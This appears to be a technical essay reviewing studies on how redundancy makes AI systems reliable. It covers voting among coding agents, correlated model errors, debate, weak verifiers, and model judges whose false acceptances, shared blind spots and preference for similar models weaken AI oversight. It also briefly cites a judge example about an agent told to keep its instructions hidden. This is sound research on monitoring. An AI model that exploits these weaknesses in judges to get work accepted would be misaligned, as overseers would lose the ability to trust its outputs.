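Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working without communicating, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial of one million tests. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent,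 enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some supporters of N-version programming objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers wrote that they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Their result doesn't imply that voting is useless, since a vote can still remove many failures when failures are correlated.

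In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined five coding tools with various models to make 23 pairings, and asked each pairing for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 48 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

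Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. The researchers also calculated the result of a majority vote for every possible group of three programs.

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Share that never failed | 56.3% | 68.5% |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Median failures | 0 | 0 |
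| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

The fall in mean failures from 387 to 131 overstates what a typical user would gain. One bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and much of the benefit came from outvoting it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including every accepted program written with OpenAI's Codex, and voting could not have improved on those 27 in these tests.

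The acceptance tests couldn't identify the good programs. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests about 92% of the time. Even the worst program, which failed on about 1% of inputs, had roughly a 12% chance of passing. Voting protects a user who doesn't know which program is bad, as long as most of the others don't share its fault.

Nearly all the coincident failures seem to come from one mistake. Two parts of the specification ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

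The fault appeared in all three languages and with several tools, and programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the language did not change how the programs solved the problem. A majority vote among three programs can't correct the answer when two of them use the wrong circle.

Another group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which could refer to either the angle between two lines or the angle on the other side. The two readings give different answers when a value is very close to the limit. A majority vote then selects the more common reading, but only whoever wrote the specification can say which one was intended.

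The experiment used one specification and one program from each combination of tool, model and language. Another run could produce different counts, and a large service that changes state over time may have different kinds of faults. However, this repetition of the 1986 experiment supports both sides' main claims, because the programs did not fail independently and voting still removed some failures.

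### How much of the possible gain remains

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied coincident failure over many more tasks. They used 12 models, five programming languages and three prompt styles to generate solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. They discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, much as a team would reject obviously broken programs before a vote.

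For each pair of solutions, the researchers compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance, which is F₁F₂/T if the solutions fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests. If two solutions each fail four of 20 tests, they would be expected to share 0.8 failures on average, and three shared failures would be about three standard deviations above that. Across all pairs, the average excess was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

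Some of this excess arises because certain tests are harder for every program, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. This makes it harder to say why the programs fail together, but a vote fails whenever most of them do, whatever the reason.

On average, single solutions passed every test for a problem 88% of the time. A majority of three did so 90% of the time, and a majority of five 91%. To judge these gains, the researchers calculated what voting would have achieved if the same programs had failed independently, and defined

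redundancy effectiveness = actual gain / gain under independence

Five-version voting had an effectiveness of 0.44. A gain of about three percentage points therefore replaces the roughly seven that independence would have allowed.

| Versions combined | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
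| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, changing the language helped somewhat, and changing the prompt made little difference, even with instructions to find an unconventional solution. Results also depended on which models were paired. The pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.69 with five versions. Five versions from one pair of weak models did worse together than a single solution from that pair did on average.

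The researchers also read about 650 faulty solutions to 15 of the problems. In one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Programs with different test results can therefore share one misunderstanding, and a new input may make them all fail together.

Contest problems have clear specifications and a single correct behaviour. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes programs more likely to fail independently than on ordinary software, which has more ambiguity for them to misread in the same way. However, the researchers left out the largest frontier models and deliberately excluded problems that most programs solved. The 0.44 is best read as a result for these models on moderately hard problems, and it may not hold elsewhere.

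### Different models, same wrong answer

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong without agreeing. If three of nine models give the right answer and the other six give six different wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes. Voting is most likely to fail when models give the same wrong answer to a question.

Components often fail on the same cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that, when models miss a multiple-choice question on Colombian law, they pick the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is of little use without a way to recognise the right answer. If each question had four options, random guesses from 15 people would include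 a right answer about 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is weak evidence for the benchmark analysis's interpretation that the models collectively know the answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers many more models, including 349 in one collection of test results and 71 in another. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, particularly if they had features in common. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between the two. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

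That study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, whereas in Nogueira's experiment the stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of the others. The former measured how often two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer, while Nogueira's experiment measured how often programs failed the same tests beyond what their failure rates would predict. Strong models might avoid the simple coding mistakes that weaker ones share and still choose the same wrong option on a misleading question. Neither result supports a general rule that better models work better together in a vote.

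When every model gets a question wrong, they don't always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied roughly evenly from 23% to 100%, so the models split on some questions and all chose the same wrong answer on others. When they all choose the same answer, the answer key may be wrong, so it should be checked before the case is counted as a shared error.

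### Repeated runs of one model

MAKER's double errors showed that one model can repeat a mistake even on very simple moves. Less uniform tasks provide stronger evidence.

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether contracts supported, contradicted or did not mention particular statements. Each model answered 12 times for each of 30 statements, with changes to what else it saw and which answers it had to give. GPT-6 Astra gave the same wrong answer all 12 times on six statements, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so on one.

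The researchers then calculated how a vote of three answers would have changed the accuracy of four of the models. Accuracy changed by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points with three identical requests, and rose by between 0.19 and 1.11 points with three different forms of the request. On statements from another 93 contracts, the changes ranged from −1.02 to +0.36 points. None of these differences was statistically clear, and a vote of three costs three times as much as a single call. One model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, gave the same answer to all 12 identical requests for each of the 30 statements, so voting couldn't have changed any of its decisions.

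Voting can also select a repeated error when the model sometimes finds the right answer. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models plan how to combine 26 tools for disaster response. They collected many plans for each of 183 tasks and chose the most common one. On 10% to 19% of the tasks, depending on the model and method, at least one plan was right but the vote chose a wrong one. The researchers examined 60 of these cases, and 57 of the winning plans had real mistakes, such as using the wrong tool or sending the wrong information to the next step.

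Making more attempts increased the chance of finding a correct plan much more than the chance of choosing one. In one run with Qwen3.5-9B, the number of tasks with at least one correct plan rose from 107 after one attempt to 159 after 34. The number on which the vote chose correctly stayed between 124 and 129 from the fourth attempt onwards. By then, the vote had removed most of the errors that varied enough between attempts for it to correct.

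In the voter simulation in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Claude underestimated the Democratic share among male voters by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points in all three US elections studied. Its repeated runs almost always agreed, and an analyst might have taken that agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### When the vote is no better than its best member

The votes in the Colombian law benchmark and Nogueira's experiment did not beat the best single model. Correlation is one reason, but unequal components can produce the same result even when they fail independently. If three components err with probabilities e₁, e₂ and e₃, the majority errs with probability

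e₁e₂ + e₁e₃ + e₂e₃ − 2e₁e₂e₃

If three components err independently, the best 1% of the time and the other two 15% each, their majority vote errs 2.5% of the time, because the two weaker components can outvote the best one. If the weaker two each err only 5% of the time, the vote errs about 0.35% of the time, which is better than using the best component alone.

A weighted vote can take these differences into account. For independent components answering a yes-or-no question, the best weight for each is ln((1 − e)/e), where e is its error rate, provided that neither answer is more likely in advance. A component that errs 1% of the time gets a weight of 4.6, and one that errs 15% of the time gets 1.7. The two weaker components have a combined weight of about 3.5, so they can never outvote the best one, and running them doesn't change the result. If the weaker components share errors, they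 should get even less weight.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, built a vote of this unequal kind. Three models read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the codes for a substance's hazard statements, such as the one for a flammable liquid. The system kept every code that a majority of the models reported. The researchers ran it ten times on each of nine substances and counted an answer as correct only if its codes exactly matched the official list.

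GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini-2.5-Flash made seven, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30. The vote masked 36 of these 37 mistakes. It failed only once in 90 attempts, which was much better than Qwen and apparently better than Gemini, but not better than GPT-5-mini alone.

Voting on each code separately lets different mistakes cancel out. If one of three models omits code A and another omits code B, each code still gets two votes and the final list is complete. Voting on whole lists would produce no majority, because all three lists differ. The right size of item to vote on depends on how the components usually fail.

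The voting system's one failure came from its combining rule. A server error made a call to Gemini fail, and the rule then required both remaining models to report a code. Qwen omitted one, so the system lost it. If each model independently omitted a particular code 10% of the time, a two-out-of-three vote would lose the code 2.8% of the time, while a rule requiring reports from both of two models would lose it 19% of the time. Waiting for the missing answer might have avoided the error.

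Tunctürk and colleagues treat the combining rule as another component that can fail, and its failures set a minimum error rate for the system, as in von Neumann's design. They calculate that a rule that failed on 5% of cases would remove most of the vote's advantage over Gemini. As the server error showed, the rule includes how the code handles late, missing or badly formatted answers.

The sample is too small to settle how these models compare. The researchers chose the nine substances for convenience, and ten runs on one substance are not ten independent cases. All seven of Gemini's failures came from the same substance. If the models failed independently, Gemini and Qwen would be expected to fail together in about three runs, but they never did. This is weak evidence that the models complement each other, because each model's failures fell on only a few substances. Of the seven substances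 with several hazard codes, Gemini failed on one and Qwen on three, so chance alone would put their failures on different substances more than half the time. The official codes are also public, so the models may have remembered some of them from training instead of reading the page.

### What diversity buys and how to measure it

Diversity is most valuable when one component is bad and nobody has identified it. It let groups of three programs written by coding agents outvote the one that failed 10,469 times, and it masked nearly all of Qwen's omissions. It can also protect a system when a provider changes one of its models for the worse. A majority of the components must be right on the cases where one fails, but they need not be completely independent.

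To find out whether a vote provides this protection, a developer needs to test every component on the same set of cases, with known answers and similar to those the system will handle. The developer has to record the result for each case, because average scores don't show which errors coincide. The most useful comparison is between the error rate of the complete system, including its combining rule, and that of the best single component. For a fair comparison, the developer should choose the best component on one set of cases, then test that component and the complete system on another.

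Two components that each fail on 50 of 1,000 cases would share an average of 2.5 failures if they failed independently. If they share 20, the developer should read those cases and look for a common cause. Adding a third component that also fails on most of them would waste money, however good its average score.

The test has to be large enough to include cases with the common cause. In the example with misleading documents, a sample of 100 cases has about a 13% chance of containing no such document, and the nine models would then look almost perfect. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20. Difficult cases also need separate attention, because correlation in Nogueira's experiment was stronger on edge cases than on ordinary ones. A developer can add extra difficult cases but should then weight the results by how often such cases occur in use.

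This kind of measurement becomes impractical for very rare failures. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. A developer would need about 300 million cases without a joint failure to show directly, with 95% confidence, that joint failures are that rare. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at the failure rates required of life-critical software. They also considered the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

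Once a developer knows the common cause, removing it usually helps more than adding voters. The developer can rewrite an ambiguous instruction that the components misread, or give some of them a different source if they all rely on one document. One unit test with three points almost in a line would have exposed the faulty circle calculation in every program that had it, without more agents or languages.

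## Whether a model can be trusted to check another model

In many systems one model produces answers and another accepts or rejects them. The first model could be useful even if it succeeded only once in ten attempts, as long as the second recognised the successful attempt. Designers of such systems hope that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

For some tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms the answer 83 × 97. Proof checkers and good tests rely on the same difference in difficulty. The difference shrinks when the judge has to establish that something is absent. To confirm that a report uses only evidence from 2019 to 2023, a judge must find and date every piece of evidence in it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*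 (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro checked a report against this requirement and accepted it because its overall time frame was right, missing older evidence in the text.

### Retrying until the checker accepts

The formula for a coding agent that retries until its tests pass assumed that the tests accept every right program. A model acting as the checker also rejects some right answers. Let f be its false acceptance rate and r the share of right answers that it rejects, and suppose each attempt is right with probability s, independently of the others. An attempt is then both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − s)f, and both right and accepted with probability s(1 − r). The answer the system finally accepts is therefore wrong with probability

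(1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + s(1 − r)]

With f at 10% and r at 5%, the results are:

| Chance that one attempt is right (s) | Accepted answers that are wrong | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.3% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 30% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 67% | 7.0 |

The formula doesn't include the number of retries. Allowing more retries makes the system more likely to return an answer, but even unlimited retries wouldn't change any figure in the middle column.

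The checker multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by f/(1 − r), which is about 0.105 here. When the producer succeeds 5% of the time, those odds start at 19 to 1 and fall to about 2 to 1. To lower them to 1 to 100 on the same task, the checker would have to let through no more than about 0.05% of wrong answers.

When tasks vary in difficulty, retrying makes the accepted answers less accurate. Suppose the producer succeeds 70% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half. If the system tries each task once and returns only the answers the checker accepts, 15% of the returned answers are wrong. If it retries until every task has an accepted answer, 35% are wrong, because most of the answers accepted on later tries are for the hard tasks.

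*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, argued early on that more attempts can't reduce the checker's chance of accepting a wrong answer, so that chance limits the accuracy of the whole system. The paper was responding to the hope that a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying often enough. Other researchers had encouraged this hope by finding that the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising over thousands of attempts.

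One study used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, to test whether a weak model can match a stronger one by retrying until a checker accepts its answer. It used the tasks' ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to identify which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often than stronger models'. For several weak models, the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's single unchecked attempts, so no number of retries could have made these models as accurate as GPT-4o.

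Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm from wrong answers. When a right program counted as 1 and a wrong one as −4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. The retry formula gives a similar rule. An attempt is worth making only if s(1 − r) is greater than four times (1 − s)f. With f at 10% and r at 5%, this requires a success rate above about 30%.

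The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and for some model families accuracy declined much more slowly as attempts increased. The models are also old. But the limit follows from the arithmetic and applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers, including another language model.

### How often model judges are wrong

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges of work by AI agents. In each case, the judge read a piece of work and decided whether it met one written requirement, known as a rubric. The 2,458 cases came from research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then settled the disagreements.

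The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on requirements the work met and on those it didn't. The coding agents met 83% of their requirements, so a judge that always said yes would be right 83% of the time but would score only 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
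| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human labellers | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models did about as well as the people. This is good evidence that models can judge, particularly since the people had an advantage: the answer key was based on their own labels. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. But the researchers had removed requirements that were ambiguous or depended on taste, which are often the ones a company most wants a judge for.

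Balanced accuracy also hides the number the retry formula needs. A judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers (f) and rejects 15% of right ones (r) has the same score as one with f at 15% and r at 5%. If the producer is right half the time, 5.6% of the answers the first judge accepts are wrong, compared with 13.6% for the second. Real judges differ in this way. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient too.

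In one example from the paper, an agent had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a secret key, the agent refused, but explained that it had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge was asked whether the agent had kept its instructions hidden. It instead checked the related requirement not to reveal secrets, and answered yes because the agent had refused to reveal the key.

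How a developer uses a judge can matter as much as which model they choose. Checking several requirements in one call saves money, but on coding records all six models tested scored lower once a call contained four or five requirements, often by more than ten points. Telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These tests used only a fifth of the cases, so the figures are rough.

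### Asking the same judge again

A judge's verdict can vary between runs, so a developer might run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In the same study, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's coding score by 4.3 points and Kimi K2.6's by 3.0. No model gained more than 1.2 points on research reports. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

For GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, three votes raised the coding score by 0.6 points but nine lowered it by 3.6. To explain this, Peng and colleagues divided the requirements according to whether the judge was right on more or less than half of its nine runs. On the 80.2% where it was usually right, a vote of seven was correct 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, voting made it worse:

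| Number of votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second group | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

The final zero follows from how the groups were formed. The researchers used the same nine runs to form the groups and to hold the vote, so a nine-vote majority had to be wrong on every requirement in the second group. The 10.5% is more informative, because a judge that tossed a coin on every requirement would have been right on about 36% of its runs in a group selected this way. This judge was wrong about nine times in ten, so most of its mistakes recurred and more votes could not remove them.

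The group also has only about 33 requirements. The subset probably contained only about 29 requirements that the agents had failed to meet. These count for half the score, so a few changed verdicts could account for the 3.6-point drop.

Asking different models should help more. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, these figures are still higher than chance would produce. Two judges that each err independently on 10% of cases would have an overlap of about 5%, and both would be wrong on 1% of cases. At an overlap of 20%, both would be wrong on about 3.3% of cases, so the second judge would catch about two-thirds of the first one's errors instead of nine-tenths.

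The errors that judges share may be the ones that look safest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that another judge had got wrong with especially high confidence. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected. In five of these cases, all five judges in the study gave a text the top mark for coherence when the human label was one level lower. Some of these labels may be wrong, because people can easily disagree about one level of coherence. A rule that sends only disputed verdicts to a person would miss at least 50 of the 84 errors, because the 34 verdicts that differed came from at most 34 cases.

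### Picking the right answer from a group

A system that has to choose among several candidate answers can choose a wrong one even when a right one is available. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a gap of up to 32.3 percentage points between the accuracy of a plurality vote, which takes the most common answer, and the accuracy of always picking a right candidate when there is one. Jarmak reports finding no corroborating result.

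The figure comes from *The Cost of Consensus*, in which Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied debate, not plain voting. They ran ten copies of a small model on each question for three rounds. In the second and third rounds, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine before answering again, and the system then took the most common answer. For comparison, they also had each copy reconsider its own answer without seeing the others. GSM-Hard has school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. MMLU-Hard, their selection from a larger benchmark, has multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting.

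| Test and model | One answer | Vote after debate | Vote after revising alone | At least one debater right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 81.0% |
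| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 69.3% |

The 32.3-point gap is the difference between 53.0% and 20.7% for Ministral on 100 mathematics problems. Much of that gap seems to come from the debate, since the vote was right 48.3% of the time when the same model's copies revised their answers alone. The other gaps in the table range from about 6 to 24 points.

Even those figures overstate what a better way of choosing could recover, particularly on MMLU-Hard, because lucky guesses count as right answers, as they do in the Colombian law benchmark. Ten random guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) therefore treats the accuracy of a perfect chooser as an upper limit on what a real system could score.

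*RE-PRESENT* (2026) supplies some of the corroboration that Jarmak lacked. It compared ways of combining different models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. The best simple rule added the logarithms of the probabilities that the models gave each option and picked the option with the highest total. With a group of small models, this rule was right 80.3% of the time, while at least one model was right 92.9% of the time. With larger models, the figures were 86.7% and 95.4%. The gaps of 12.6 and 8.7 points reflect failures to choose a right answer that at least one model had given, but some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

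The gap between the best single model and an ideal choice of model for each question can also grow by chance as more models are added. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) estimated this gap from a limited number of responses. On geometry problems, going from two models to five widened the estimated gap by 0.058 on the study's scale. When the researchers shuffled the responses so that no model had special strengths, it still widened by 0.051. A developer who sees such a gap should test on new responses whether any rule for choosing among the models can exploit it before paying for more models.

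### Debate against voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, in a simple mathematical model of debate, an AI with a wrong answer does not on average see its mistake when it reads a better argument. This is the correction that supporters of debate hope for.

In their model, each agent's belief consists of a weight for each possible answer, and the agent chooses an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After a round of debate, each agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, which gives new weights of 9 and 6, or 60% again. If all five are right, the chance rises to 11/15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 47%.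 The average stays at 60% however many rounds the agents hold. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

Voting still helps in this model because it combines the five answers without changing any agent's belief. A majority vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 67.5% after one round. Accuracy falls slightly because all five agents now share the same random swing, so their errors are no longer independent.

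The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees, which is true when identical agents all see each other's answers. More importantly, the agents only count answers. If right answers come with more convincing reasons than wrong ones, an agent that reads the reasons could give right answers extra weight, and beliefs would drift towards the truth. Beliefs would drift away from the truth if the most confident or fluent agent had more influence and was often wrong.

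Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a model. With Qwen2.5-7B, single answers averaged 72.1% accuracy, voting 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. With a larger Qwen model, voting and the better forms of debate gave nearly identical results. On simple arithmetic, however, voting with Qwen2.5-7B was right 99% of the time, while two rounds of debate in which every agent saw every answer reduced this to 76%. A fall that large suggests that the agents used each other's answers less well than a simple count would have.

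To show what a bias towards the truth could achieve, the researchers kept an agent's answer fixed once it was right. Average accuracy rose to 82.9% with five rounds of debate, but this method requires already knowing the answers. Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the correct one. In the first, agents kept an answer that matched the last majority, and in the second, they sometimes switched to the majority answer. Both versions did better than ordinary debate, but their average accuracy of roughly 74% to 76% was still slightly below that of a plain vote.

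Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the drift directly. If a share p of agents is right before a round, a share g of the wrong ones correct themselves, and a share l of the right ones abandon their answers, the share that is right changes by

(1 − p)g − pl

Debate raises the expected share of agents that are right, p, only if p is below g/(g + l), where g is the chance that a wrong agent becomes right and l is the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, g was 18.8% and l was 6.9%, so debate should have helped as long as fewer than 73% of agents were right. For Ministral, g was 10.7% and l was 70%, and debate did harm whenever more than 13% were right. Debate can therefore raise or lower the expected accuracy of real agents, whereas the martingale model predicts no change.

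Qwen's improvement did not seem to depend on what the other agents wrote, though. Its copies did slightly better when they revised their answers alone than when they debated, and better still, at 63.2%, when they read reasoning about unrelated problems. Most of the improvement apparently came from making a second attempt. On GSM-Hard each turn had a limit of 350 tokens, so another round also gave the model more room to calculate. Debate used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone.

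This is poor evidence against debate between stronger models. Each agent saw at most 140 tokens of another's reasoning, which may have cut off the step that would have changed its answer, and Bertalanič and Fortuna limit their conclusion to small, identical models without assigned roles. Choi's experiments provide some evidence that roles help. On professional medicine questions, agents told to act as a doctor, a psychologist and other specialists scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% for a vote. The difference is small, and on school mathematics the same approach did worse than voting.

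### Many weak checkers

A checker that is often wrong can still contribute useful evidence. Suppose several checkers each accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. Each acceptance doubles the odds that an answer is right, and each rejection divides them by three. If 5% of the producer's answers are right, an answer that five checkers all accept is right 63% of the time, and one that ten all accept is right 98% of the time. Only about 11% of right answers would be accepted by all ten, so a practical system combines mixed verdicts and gives better checkers more weight.

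The difficulty is knowing how good each checker is without labelling thousands of answers by hand. A set of methods called weak supervision estimates this from how often the checkers agree. In the simplest case, right and wrong answers are equally common, and each checker is equally accurate on both. Let a be twice a checker's accuracy minus 1, so that a perfect checker has an a of 1 and a coin toss has 0. If checkers i and j err independently, they agree with probability

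(1 + aᵢaⱼ)/2

The accuracies of three checkers can be calculated from how often each pair agrees, without labeling any answers. If the first two agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that uses weak supervision. Weaver scores many candidate answers with a collection of model judges and reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is. It discards the least useful checkers, weights the others by their estimated accuracy, and picks the candidate with the best combined score. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers to reasoning and mathematics problems, and no checker was larger than that model, Weaver's choices were about as accurate as the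 answers of o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. This is strong evidence that a good combining rule can find right answers that a simpler rule would miss.

But agreement reveals accuracy only if the checkers don't share errors. Suppose the first two checkers are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, while the third is right 80% of the time and errs independently. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third on 62% of answers. The same calculation would put the copies' accuracy at 100% and the third checker's at 62%, even though the third is the most accurate. More refined methods can allow for known dependence, but a developer first has to find it, most directly with a modest set of human labels.

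Jarmak describes a project by Panthi and Abdelfattah that took this precaution. Before using five models to settle 1,902 disputed cases by majority vote, the researchers compared them with human labels on 115 of the cases. The models' chance-corrected agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.77 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Five human raters reached 0.83 among themselves. The models therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, although 115 cases are too few to show how the models did on each type of dispute.

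### Judges that favour similar models

A judge's false acceptance rate depends on which model it is judging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber et al., 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. It measured the similarity of two models by how much more often their answers, including their mistakes, coincide than their accuracy would predict. It also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

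Such a preference could increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong, as the retry formula shows. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers from an unrelated model but 20% from a similar one, and rejects 5% of right answers from either. When the producer is right 70% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 4.3% to 8.3%. When it is right 5% of the time, the share rises from 67% to 80%. If the judge shares a misunderstanding with the producer, it may accept nearly every answer that contains it.

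Jarmak points out that hiding the producer's name may not remove the preference, because the judge can still recognize the producer from its writing style. Using a judge from another company also does not guarantee that its errors will differ from the producer's. Peng's study found that the ranking of judges on coding work changed somewhat depending on which model had produced the work, with correlations between rankings of 0.78 to 0.89. A judge chosen for one producer will therefore usually be a reasonable choice for another, but its error rates need to be measured again.

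Measuring the false acceptance rate requires enough wrong answers. Jarmak gives an example in which 2% of a system's outputs are clearly defective. A random sample of 100 then contains about two defects, so missing one of them changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. She recommends adding more defective outputs, and pairs of outputs that differ by one serious violation, to test how lenient the judge is.

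Even then the estimate can be rough. In another of her examples, a judge misses 8 of 40 defects, a false acceptance rate of 20%, and wrongly flags 12 of 80 good outputs. With 95% confidence, the true false acceptance rate is between about 9% and 36%. If the producer is right half the time, between 10% and 30% of the answers this judge accepts are wrong.

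## Whether human reviewers supply the missing reliability

Companies that don't trust one model to check another often ask a person to approve the output before it takes effect. That person also has a false acceptance rate. Hospitals have studied human checkers for decades, mostly people checking each other's work.

### Nurses who check each other

In many hospitals, a second nurse must confirm certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

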